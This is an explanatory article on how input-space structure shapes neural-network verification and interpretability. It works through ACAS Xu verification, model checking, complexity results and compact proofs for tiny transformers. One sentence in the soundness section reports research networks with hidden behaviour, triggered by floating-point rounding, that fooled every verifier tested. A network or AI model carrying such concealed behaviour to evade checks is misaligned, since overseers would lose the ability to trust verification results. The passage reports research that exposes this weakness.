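# How interpretability and verification depend on the structure of the input space

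## Input spaces, guarantees and the three methods compared

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the network behaves acceptably on every input in a stated set. Interpretability research tries to explain what a network computes internally and why it produces its outputs. Both depend heavily on the network's *input space*, the set of all inputs it could receive. An aircraft controller may take five numbers, each with a name and a unit. An image classifier takes hundreds or thousands of brightness values, and a chat model takes any text a person types. Researchers have proved strong statements about small controllers and nothing comparable about chat models. Much of the difference comes from what people can write down about the inputs.

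### The form of a guarantee

A test checks one input, while a proof covers a set of them. In the notation of Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, a network is a function f, and a guarantee about it has the form

∀x ∈ X, P(f(x))

or in words: for every x in X, the output f(x) has property P. (They write ψ for P.) X and P together make up the *specification*. A single x in X whose output lacks the property refutes the guarantee. Verification programs therefore usually search for such a counterexample, and they have a proof once they can show that none exists.

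A small network shows how much the results of tests can differ from what can be proved. Much of the verification literature deals with *ReLU networks*. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results to a constant, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. The name, short for "rectified linear unit", refers to that last step. *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes by Bollig (2026), gives a network with two inputs and three such units that computes exactly the larger of its two inputs. Bollig then replaces the weights with less tidy ones, more like those training produces. The output is now 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9), and 92.79 for (4, 93), so the network still seems to compute approximately the maximum.

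Suppose someone turns that impression into a guarantee that, for every pair of inputs between 0 and 100, the output is within 1 of the larger input. All three of Bollig's values are consistent with this guarantee, but it is false, because the network outputs 107.9 at (100, 0). If we restrict X to the pairs whose second number is at least a tenth of the first, the guarantee is true with the same weights and the same P.

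So a guarantee requires that we can write down X and P, and that some analysis covers all of X. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) similarly divides the problem into a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model matters when P concerns the effects of the output. If a network outputs "turn left", whether the aircraft then hits something depends on how aircraft move, so a proof that there will be no collision holds only relative to a model of that motion.

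P is often hard to write down. Bollig gives the example of a classifier of animal pictures. Proving that it labels dogs as dogs requires a mathematical definition of which pictures show a dog, and anyone who had that definition would probably not need the network. People prove narrower properties instead. One is robustness, which means that small changes to an image don't change its label. Another is fairness, which means that two loan applicants who differ only in sensitive features, such as gender, get the same decision. The fairness property can be written in one line of logic because gender is a separate, named input. If the network read the applicants' letters instead, the property could not be written this way.

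Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, frames the difficulty with X as a question of what to quantify over. For an ordinary program the answer can be "all integers". A learned model only has to work on the sort of data the world produces, and Wing suggests quantifying over some probability distributions of data, but not all. She also sees a circularity, because whoever specifies the unseen data will probably make the same assumptions that went into building the model, and the proof would not reveal an error in those assumptions. She suggests checking the data specification by separate statistical means, or starting with one small enough for a person to inspect.

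### A controller, an image and a prompt

*Agent Design Space*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, describes a very simple controller, a thermostat. It is either off or heating, and the room is cold, comfortable or hot. That makes 2 × 3 = 6 states, and a person can write the correct action beside each. This is a *factored state space*, meaning that its points are combinations of values of a few separately meaningful variables. Real controllers usually take measurements with a continuous range, so nobody can list their states, but one line can still describe an infinite X, such as "distance between 1 and 5 kilometres, speed below 200 metres per second". P can be stated using the same variables.

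The textbook's image example is a 28 × 28 grid of black or white pixels for recognising handwritten digits. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ such images, or about 10²³⁶. The full set is easy to define, but nearly all of the images are noise, and there is no known definition of the subset that shows a 7. Individual pixels don't help, because a black pixel in row 10 can belong to almost any digit. However, images do have a usable notion of nearness. If every pixel of a greyscale photograph becomes very slightly brighter or darker, the photograph still shows the same thing. Verification researchers therefore often take X to be a *perturbation ball*, the set of all inputs within a stated small distance of one given image, and take P to be "the label stays the same".

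That is a much smaller claim than "the classifier recognises sevens", and the choice of ball is partly arbitrary. Wing points out that for some vision tasks we would rather cover rotated or darkened images than arbitrary small changes to pixels. The right choice also depends on what the network is for. A network that spots cars on the road should ignore a dent in the door, but one that inspects cars in a factory needs to detect it.

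Text reaches a language model as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through many layers that combine the numbers at one position with those at others, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of exactly 100 tokens.

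Text is discrete, like the thermostat's states and unlike a speed or a distance, but the token positions in a prompt have no fixed meaning, so a prompt can't be treated as a large control panel with one dial per token. "Room temperature" means the same thing in all six states of the thermostat, whereas the seventh token of a prompt may be "not", a comma or part of a surname, and adding a word at the start shifts every later token. Nor can any condition on individual tokens pick out the set of prompts that request a particular action. If a system controls a valve, the prompts "Open the valve", "Do not open the valve" and "Translate into French: open the valve" all contain "open", but only the first is a request to open anything. There is also no obvious replacement for the perturbation ball, since swapping "now" for "not" changes one token and can reverse the meaning.

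Text has plenty of structure, but it lies in the relations between tokens. Poole and Mackworth make the related, more general point that an agent dealing with an unbounded set, such as the set of all sentences, has to reason about relations because it cannot rely on listing states or even features.

### Model checking and state explosion

Model checking is older than the verification of neural networks, and it shows how a factored state space can be useful. Edmund Clarke, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for the technique, describes it as an "intelligent, exhaustive search" through the states of a finite system (Clarke, in *Model Checking*). The standard teaching example is a microwave oven. Auguston's *Example 30. Model of Microwave Oven* uses four yes/no variables: Start, Close (the door is closed), Heat and Error. Of the 16 possible combinations, seven occur in the model, with twelve transitions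 between them, such as closing the door or pressing reset.

In Auguston's oven model, Heat is true in two of the seven states, and Close is true in both, which is enough to prove that whenever the oven is hot, the door is closed. *Temporal Logic with LTL and CTL* (Lüth, 2025) checks the same property on a very similar oven.

Auguston asks whether the oven always heats up at some point after Start. His tool generated 28 paths through the model in about 1.4 seconds and found two counterexamples. In both, somebody presses Start while the door is open, which causes an error, then closes the door, resets the oven, and opens the door again without cooking anything. In one, they also open and close the door an extra time before the reset. Clarke considers these traces extremely useful for finding obscure errors because they show how the failure comes about.

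The problem is that each additional yes/no variable doubles the number of combinations, so thirty of them give 1,073,741,824. A variable with *n* possible values multiplies the total by *n*. If the oven gets a timer stored as a 32-bit integer, its 16 combinations become about 69 billion, and Lüth treats one such integer as enough to make checking intractable. In *State explosion*, Tripakis (2019) counts 2⁹⁶ states, more than 10²⁸, for a program with just three such integers.

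Clarke regards this *state explosion* as unavoidable in the worst case, but reports considerable progress on the kinds of system that come up in practice. One remedy is to represent a set of states by a logical formula, which can stay short when each variable depends on only a few others. Another is abstraction. In Lüth's example, the checker records only whether an integer is zero or greater than zero, which reduces four billion values to two. Abstraction requires knowing which distinctions matter. This is fairly obvious for a timer, but nobody knows what the corresponding simplification would be for pixel 412 or the seventh token.

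### Soundness and completeness

A verification method is *sound* if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound, but of the two properties it is the one that safety requires. A search for counterexamples that reports "safe" whenever it finds none is not sound. Checking only Auguston's 28 paths is not sound either, because they pass through each loop at most once, and a longer path could still have failed even if all 28 had passed.

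Cousot (2008), in *Abstract Interpretation*, explains that because program proofs are undecidable in general, every automatic tool must sometimes run forever, miss errors or raise false alarms. Plain layered ReLU networks are easier to verify because they contain no loops. Bollig proves that an algorithm can settle any specification that combines such networks with linear inequalities. However, the robustness problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that a complete verifier takes exponential time in the worst case.

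Both terms also apply only to the mathematical object under analysis. Cousot notes that model checking may be sound on the model and unsound on the real system. The oven proof, for example, assumes that the door sensor works. For neural networks, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that verifiers prove facts about a network in exact arithmetic, while the deployed network runs on hardware that rounds. With rounding, the order of a sum can change its result: 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, and 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 as 1. The three researchers built networks with hidden behaviour triggered by such details of the hardware and software, and these networks misled every verifier they tested.

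*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions". It adds that, with the models and methods of the time, such techniques could not give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave.

### What each method claims

*Exact verification* yields a proof or a counterexample. The verifier translates the network, X and the negation of P into equations and inequalities. A solver then looks for an input that satisfies them all, splitting the problem into cases according to which ReLU units output zero. For Bollig's untidy network, it would return a counterexample such as (100, 0). In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the condition for exact solutions is that the network and both halves of the specification are piecewise linear, that is, made of straight pieces. Ranges of named variables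 easily meet this condition, but a standard transformer fails it because its layers multiply computed values by one another.

*Abstract interpretation*, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analysing programs, yields an enclosing bound. It starts from a simple shape that contains all of X, such as a range for each variable, and pushes the shape through the computation so that the final shape is certain to contain every possible output. The result is sound but can be loose. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and the sum of (x₁ + x₂) and (x₁ − x₂) is 2x₁, which never exceeds 2. An analysis that tracks only ranges gives each bracket an upper bound of 2 and the sum an upper bound of 4, because it doesn't record that both brackets contain the same x₂. It can therefore only return "unknown" when checking whether the sum stays below 3. More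 elaborate shapes keep track of such dependencies but take more computation. For neural networks, this style of analysis is usually called bound propagation.

*Sparse-feature interpretability* yields a description supported by data. It usually relies on a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to reconstruct the first network's internal activations as a combination of a few active *features* from a large dictionary. Researchers look at which inputs activate a feature and give it a label, such as "legal language". The label means that the feature was active on legal text among the inputs they examined. Other inputs may activate it for different reasons, and the reconstruction is only approximate, so part of the computation may be missing from the dictionary. Soundness has no direct equivalent here. The closest is *faithfulness*, which is how closely the explanation matches what the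 model computes, and researchers measure it on samples.

But the method needs neither X nor P, only a supply of inputs, so researchers can use it on language models, where the other two are hard to apply. A more ambitious hope is that features behave like separately meaningful variables, in which case they might give text something like the factored description that its tokens lack. Some work already tries to combine explanation with proof. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses neural network verifiers in the search for circuits, the parts of a network that account for a particular behaviour. A claim about a circuit can then hold for a whole set of inputs instead of a sample, but only if someone has specified that set.

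## The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network and its five inputs

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft approaches, the system advises either a turn or no action. A neural-network prototype of the system has become a standard test case for exact verification. Each network in the prototype has only five inputs, all physical quantities with units.

The ACAS Xu networks replace a table of scores, computed in advance, that rate how good each possible piece of advice would be in each situation. According to Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, the table covers a grid of 120 million situations with five scores each, or 600 million numbers. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, put its size at over two gigabytes and report concern that certified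 aircraft hardware may not have that much memory. The networks that imitate the table need less than three megabytes.

Seven quantities describe an encounter between two aircraft, and five of them are inputs to the network. The *ownship* is the aircraft that receives the advice, and the *intruder* is the other one.

| Input | Symbol | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the aircraft | ρ | 0 to 60,760 feet (18.5 km) |
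| Direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | θ | −π to π radians |
| Heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | ψ | −π to π radians |
| Speed of the ownship | v_own | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Speed of the intruder | v_int | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |

The other two quantities, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which network runs. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second) and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The designers chose nine values for the time, which with five advisories makes 45 networks. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units and outputs a score for each advisory. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

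### Ten properties

Engineers had tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that such tests can't rule out a bad output somewhere between the tested points. They wrote ten properties to prove instead. In words, the third is that if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the ownship, the network never advises clear of conflict. The corresponding set of inputs is

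1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960

and the condition on the output is that the score for clear of conflict is not the lowest of the five. An angle of 0.06 radians is about 3.4 degrees, and a ψ of 3.10 is within 2.4 degrees of exactly head-on. This is the factored case at its most convenient, since a pilot could check whether it is the right set.

### How Reluplex works

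Reluplex, the program Katz and colleagues built to check these properties, searches for a counterexample. A counterexample to the third property is a set of five input values, within the ranges above, for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score.

Most of the search involves only linear constraints. Each unit's weighted sum is a linear equation, and the input ranges and the comparisons between scores are linear inequalities. A standard algorithm called the simplex method can find values that satisfy a list of such constraints, or show that there are none. The ReLU step is the exception, because it has two cases:

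- *active*: the sum is at least zero, and the output equals the sum
- *inactive*: the sum is at most zero, and the output is zero

Each case is linear, so the simplex method can check the network once a case is chosen for each of the 300 units. But checking every combination would take 2³⁰⁰ runs, or about 10⁹⁰.

Reluplex delays these choices as long as possible. It gives each ReLU unit two variables, one for its input sum and one for its output, and temporarily allows them to be inconsistent. Then it repairs one broken constraint at a time. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that has one input x and two hidden units, which compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The output y is the sum of the two. They ask whether any x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1.

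1. All variables start at 0. This breaks the requirement that y is at least 0.5, so Reluplex raises y to 0.5.
2. Since y has to equal the sum of the two units' outputs, Reluplex raises the first unit's output to 0.5.
3. The first unit now has a sum of 0 and an output of 0.5, which is impossible for a ReLU. Reluplex raises the sum to 0.5.
4. That sum has to equal x, so x becomes 0.5. The second unit's sum becomes −0.5, and its output correctly stays at 0.

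Every constraint now holds, and x = 0.5 is an answer. Reluplex never had to decide in advance whether either unit was active.

Repairs don't always converge like this. After repairing the same ReLU five times, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases. It first assumes that the unit is active, and if that case fails, it tries the inactive one. It also keeps tightening the bounds on the variables. If the bounds show that a unit's sum can't be negative, the unit must be active, and no split is necessary. Katz and colleagues often saw that after Reluplex had split on about 10% of the units, the bounds determined whether each of the others was active. When the bounds contradict each other, Reluplex abandons the current case and can sometimes undo several nested splits at once.

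Katz and colleagues prove that this procedure is sound and complete in exact arithmetic. Their program uses rounded arithmetic because exact fractions would be at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrects it if necessary, but they acknowledge that these checks don't guarantee soundness.

### Run times in 2017 and now

| Property, in words | Networks | Result in 2017 | Hours |
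|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for clear of conflict stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: clear of conflict is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never clear of conflict | 42 | proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, flying away more slowly than the ownship: never clear of conflict | 42 | proved | 3.5 |
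| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far away: clear of conflict | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | violated | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": strong left | 1 | proved | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away, with a different network: clear of conflict | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

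Katz and colleagues regard the violations of property 2 as acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The violation of property 8 was a real discrepancy between the network and the table. Simulations had also shown it, and the plan was to retrain the network.

For property 3, Reluplex needed 52,080 splits across all 42 networks, or about 1,240 per network, which is far fewer than 2³⁰⁰. On eight simpler problems with a four-hour limit, the best general-purpose solver solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight, seven of them in under ten seconds.

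Verifiers soon became faster. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, credit a tool from 2020 as the first to handle properties 1 to 4 within ten minutes per case. It also settled property 7, in 1.7 hours. Most times have since fallen to seconds or tens of seconds, according to the per-problem results in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). On one of the 2025 problems, six tools proved the property in 1.6 to 18 seconds. The 2026 competition included 186 ACAS Xu problems, each pairing one network with one property. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list a combined time limit of six hours for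 them, an average of under two minutes each.

Some of the improvement comes from graphics processors, which most of the tools now use. Some also comes from splitting the inputs instead of the ReLUs, which is practical because there are so few inputs. A tool cuts the range of one input in half, computes bounds on the network's output for each half, and keeps cutting wherever the bounds are too loose to decide whether the property holds. Splitting a problem into cases until an easily computed bound settles each one is called *branch and bound*. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, applies it to the inputs for smaller problems and to the ReLUs for larger networks. Halving all five input ranges of an ACAS Xu network once gives 32 boxes, while halving the range of every pixel in a 28 × 28 image gives 2⁷⁸⁴.

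### Rounding the inputs to a grid

Jia and Rinard put a rounding step in front of the network, so that the distance becomes one of 32 values, each angle one of 41 and each speed one of 4. The network can then receive only 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 different inputs, and a computer can run it on all of them. To verify a property that covers a set of inputs X, the computer looks up the outputs for every grid point to which the inputs in X might round, without analysing the inside of the network.

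The original training data were unavailable for regulatory reasons, so Jia and Rinard trained their own networks on data from a related open-source system. These networks cover speeds from 50 to 200 feet per second, much lower than those in the original networks. One had five hidden layers of 50 units, and the other had seven of 100. Running all 860,672 inputs on one processor core took 0.38 seconds for the smaller network and 0.87 seconds for the larger one. Property 9 involves only 60 of the grid points, and running those took 0.002 seconds for either network. ReluVal, a verifier that analyses the network's internal computation, took 0.6 seconds for the smaller network and 171 seconds for the larger one.

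Checking every grid point works for any type of network because it only requires running the network. It also removes the gap between exact and rounded arithmetic that Szász and colleagues exploited, provided the check uses the same implementation as the aircraft. Jia and Rinard note that Reluplex had occasionally reported false counterexamples because of rounding errors.

The resulting guarantee is exact, but it applies to the network with the rounding step, so the aircraft has to round its measurements too. This seems a minor drawback for ACAS Xu, because the original table also used the nearest grid point for situations between grid points, and Jia and Rinard's networks gave the same advisory as the table for 96.9% and 98.5% of its entries. The number of inputs is a bigger obstacle. With ten values per input, five inputs give 100,000 grid points, and a 28 × 28 image gives 10⁷⁸⁴.

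### Proofs about one output and collisions

All ten properties concern a single output at a single moment, so checking them is called *open-loop* verification. *Closed-loop* verification also follows what happens next, as the aircraft move, the network gives new advice, and the ownship turns. ACAS Xu is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and checking that it does so requires closed-loop verification.

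Property 3 shows that an open-loop proof may have little to do with preventing collisions. Two aircraft that satisfy its conditions are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at roughly 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a turn of three degrees per second moves the ownship sideways by only about 22 feet. The proof is correct, but if both aircraft are at the same altitude, any advice from the network comes too late to prevent a near mid-air collision.

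Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proved that the ownship stays safe in ten closed-loop scenarios in which both aircraft fly at the same altitude, but each scenario covers only a limited region of starting positions. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted to cover the full range of positions, headings and speeds. They assumed conditions that favoured the system, with perfect sensors, an ownship that follows each advisory at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

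Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions. They divided all possible collision states into 1,267,200 small cells, according to position, speeds, heading, previous advisory and whether the aircraft were changing altitude relative to each other. For each cell, their program computed exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. It rounded those earlier states to a grid, ran the networks on them and kept the ones that would have led to the required advisory. It then went back another second from those states, and so on. If no states remain, the cell is safe. If the program reaches a state in which the aircraft are still out of range of each other, it has found a path to a collision, at least for the rounded system. Bak and Tran then replayed the path with the original networks and no rounding. If the collision disappeared, they made the grid finer and tried again.

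The program usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also occurred in the original system. In one case, the ownship flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The networks start advising right turns as soon as the intruder comes into range and continue for almost a minute, but the ownship is too slow to get away. Another case is worse because there would have been no collision without ACAS Xu. The ownship has already left the path of an intruder catching up from behind, but the networks steer it back in front of the intruder.

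The earlier proofs did not exclude that second case because none of the ten properties covers any state on the path to the collision. The unnecessary turn begins when the intruder is 54,540 feet away. Property 6, which Katz and colleagues had proved for the network running at that moment, requires clear of conflict when the intruder is far away, but its inequalities restrict ψ to a band of 0.005 radians, or 0.3 degrees, in which the aircraft fly in opposite directions. Here ψ is −17 degrees. The distance, θ and both speeds are all within the ranges of property 6, so ψ alone puts the situation outside it.

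Wider ranges could have exposed this error. They wouldn't have helped with the slow ownship, where no single output is clearly wrong. To rule out that collision, the analysis has to include the motion of the aircraft, the switching between networks, and a formula that converts positions into the five inputs. Plane geometry gives that formula for ACAS Xu, but there is none for a controller that works from camera images.

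Bak and Tran proved that the rounded system has no collisions when the ownship flies at 1,000 feet per second or faster. The proof covered 3.7 million cells and took 32 minutes. For ownship speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found another collision in the original system. Random testing finds some of these failures. About 17 of every 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal altitude ended in a collision. But in 100 batches of that size, the intruder in every collision was flying faster than 927 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at 390.

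Real intruders also turn, and Sheikhi and Bak (2023) simulated steady turns in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*. In their broadest test, which varied the intruder's position, heading and speed as well as the ownship's speed, collisions were roughly 50 to 75 times as frequent as with straight flight. When they held some of these values fixed, the effect varied widely, and some turns led to fewer collisions. They considered a full closed-loop proof for the unmodified networks to be beyond the tools of the time. Open-loop and closed-loop verification still have separate competitions, according to Sasaki and colleagues' 2026 report on the closed-loop one.

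### Why the number of inputs matters

A ReLU network is linear as long as none of its units switches between active and inactive, so its input space divides into regions with one linear formula in each. With one input, each of the 50 units in the first hidden layer can switch at one point, and 50 points divide a line into 51 regions. With two inputs, each unit switches along a line, and 50 lines divide a plane into up to 1,276 regions. With d inputs and n units, the number of regions grows roughly as nᵈ. The next hidden layer can divide every region again in the same way, so a network with l layers, l − 1 of them hidden, has up to about n⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ᵈ regions.

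A simple complete algorithm is therefore to list the regions and solve one linear problem in each. For an ACAS Xu network, n is 50, d is 5 and l is 7 (six hidden layers and the output layer), so the limit on the number of regions is about 50³⁰, or 10⁵¹. If the 300 units were independent, the limit would be 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Having only five inputs therefore rules out nearly all combinations of active and inactive units before the search starts. With 784 inputs, the formula gives a number far above 2³⁰⁰, so it doesn't exclude any combinations.

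Even 10⁵¹ regions are far too many to list. Reluplex needed only about a thousand splits per network for property 3 because X was a small part of the input space and the bounds determined whether most units were active or inactive. The formula describes the worst case, and theorists want to know whether a better algorithm could improve on it for networks with few inputs. Ideally, the number of inputs would affect only a separate factor, as in a run time of 2ᵈ × n³. Problems that have an algorithm of this kind are called *fixed-parameter tractable*. With five inputs, such an algorithm would remain practical for very wide networks, whereas under the formula for listing regions, doubling the width of an ACAS Xu network multiplies the work by 2³⁰, about a billion.

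Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, showed that verification is probably not fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs. For networks with a fixed number of layers l, even deciding whether a network with one output ever produces a positive number is W[l−1]-hard in the number of inputs. The classes W[1], W[2] and so on form a hierarchy, with potentially harder problems at each level, and problems that are hard for these classes are widely believed not to be fixed-parameter tractable. Each additional layer raises the proven hardness of verification by one level.

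Froese and colleagues' proof for l = 2 starts from the puzzle of deciding whether a graph whose nodes have k colours contains k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to one another. They show how to turn any such graph quickly into a network with k inputs and one hidden layer. If the group exists, the network's maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2, the number of nodes plus the number of connections in the group. Otherwise the maximum is at least 1 lower. A verifier that was fast for small numbers of inputs could therefore solve the puzzle quickly for small k, which most complexity theorists believe is impossible.

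If the number of layers is unlimited, verification is NP-hard even for networks with a single input, so having few inputs does not by itself make the problem tractable.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Froese and colleagues also made the stronger claim that listing the regions is essentially the best possible algorithm, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables n. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula made up of clauses with three terms each.

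In October 2026, a few weeks after Froese and colleagues revised their paper, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose run time grows more slowly than any exponential function of n, with a proof formalized in the proof-checking language Lean. The claim that listing regions is optimal therefore no longer has support. It could still be true, because a faster algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't automatically give a faster verifier, but there may be a much better worst-case method for networks with few inputs.

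The other results still hold. NP-hardness never depended on the hypothesis, and it means that no verifier can be fast on all networks unless P = NP, which remains unresolved. The W[l−1]-hardness proof is also still valid, because it only converts one problem into another. To conclude from it that verification is not fixed-parameter tractable, one must also assume that some problems in the W classes are not. The Exponential Time Hypothesis would have implied this assumption, so refuting the hypothesis removes one argument for the assumption but doesn't contradict it.

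OpenAI's algorithm changes nothing for anyone running a verifier. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it uses exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a formula large enough for it to do anything else.

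## Small transformers whose every input can be listed

The ACAS Xu networks take continuous measurements, so nobody could run them on every input until Jia and Rinard added a step that rounds the measurements first. A network that reads k tokens from a vocabulary of v needs no rounding because it has only vᵏ possible inputs, and a computer can run them all when v and k are small. Such networks have little practical use, but researchers can use them to check an explanation of a network's internal workings against every input instead of a sample.

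### Modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 113, or find the remainder of a + b after division by 113. Each input is a pair of numbers, a and b, followed by an equals sign, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 inputs. They trained on 30% of the pairs and tested on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

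The numbers reach the network as 113 unrelated symbols, and nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. In the trained weights, Nanda and colleagues found this algorithm:

1. The first layer places each number on a circle. It turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and does the same for b. It does this for several values of k.
2. The middle layers add the two angles, using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching one for the sine.
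3. For each possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(w(a + b − c)) and adds up the results for the different values of k. The answer with the highest total wins.

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct remainder. With a single k, the best wrong answer would score almost as high, at cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. The network studied most closely uses k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the five cosines were added with equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer only about 2.6.

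This formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues deleted the five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance, and when they deleted all the others, performance improved slightly. They also used the algorithm to measure progress during training, and found that the algorithm had been forming gradually long before test accuracy jumped. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers have demonstrated such progress measures most completely in grokking.

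None of this is needed to measure the network's accuracy, since running all 12,769 inputs takes a moment and gives the exact figure. For a guarantee, an explanation is useful only if it establishes the accuracy with less work than running every input. The algorithm suggests how an explanation might do this. The formula's score depends only on a + b − c, so checking 113 values of that difference determines the formula's accuracy on all pairs. The remaining step is to bound how far the real network departs from the formula.

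### From an attention head to a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove accuracy in this way for an even simpler transformer, with one layer and no ReLU units. It receives four integers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. The 151 networks they trained from different random starting points had an average accuracy of 99.92%.

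Their theorems have the form "the accuracy over all inputs is at least b". This is weaker than the guarantees for ACAS Xu, which allow no exceptions in X. Each proof consists of a program that calculates b from the weights and a mathematical argument that the program never returns more than the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. At one extreme, the program runs the network on every input and returns the exact accuracy. At the other, it returns 0 without using the weights, which is a valid but *vacuous* bound.

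The network finds the largest number using an *attention head*, which gives each of the four tokens a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of what the tokens contribute. Gross and colleagues found that the weight depends almost entirely on the size of the number, and that the order of the tokens hardly matters. A number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number 1 below it, so 60 gets about 41 times the weight of 57. Each token mostly contributes a higher score for itself as the answer, so the head in effect copies the largest number by giving it the most weight.

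Their first shortened proof relies on the weighted average. Suppose the input is 40, 50, 63, 10. Once we multiply out the common denominator of the weights, whether a wrong answer such as 50 could beat 63 depends on a sum with one term per token. With the last token fixed, and ignoring order, each term depends only on its own token. Two copies of whichever token, 40 or 50, has the worse term for the correct answer are at least as bad as one of each. So if the network is right on 40, 40, 63, 10 and on 50, 50, 63, 10, it is also right on 40, 50, 63, 10.

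Checking inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) is therefore enough. The number of such cases grows as v³, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. It assumes the worst order in each case to allow for the small effect of order. It needs about 2²⁵ operations (34 million), compared with 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) for running every input, partly because it calculates each token's contribution once and reuses it. On average, it proves an accuracy of at least 95.3%. This is 4.6 percentage points below the model's actual accuracy, mostly because when a three-number input fails, the program counts every mixture that depends on it as an error.

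### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

The cubic proof uses only the network's general structure and the fact that order doesn't matter. It would still be valid if the head gave more weight to small numbers, although the bound would be poor. To shorten the proof further, Gross and colleagues had to use their finding that the head gives more weight to larger numbers. They wrote 100 more programs, for a total of 102 strategies. These programs group all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst member of the group at each step. This loosens the bound by a limited amount because those numbers get little weight. Some programs also replace the 64 × 64 table of attention scores with its strongest pattern, which is about 620 times as strong as the next one.

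| Proof | Operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% (exact) |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest treatment of attention | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

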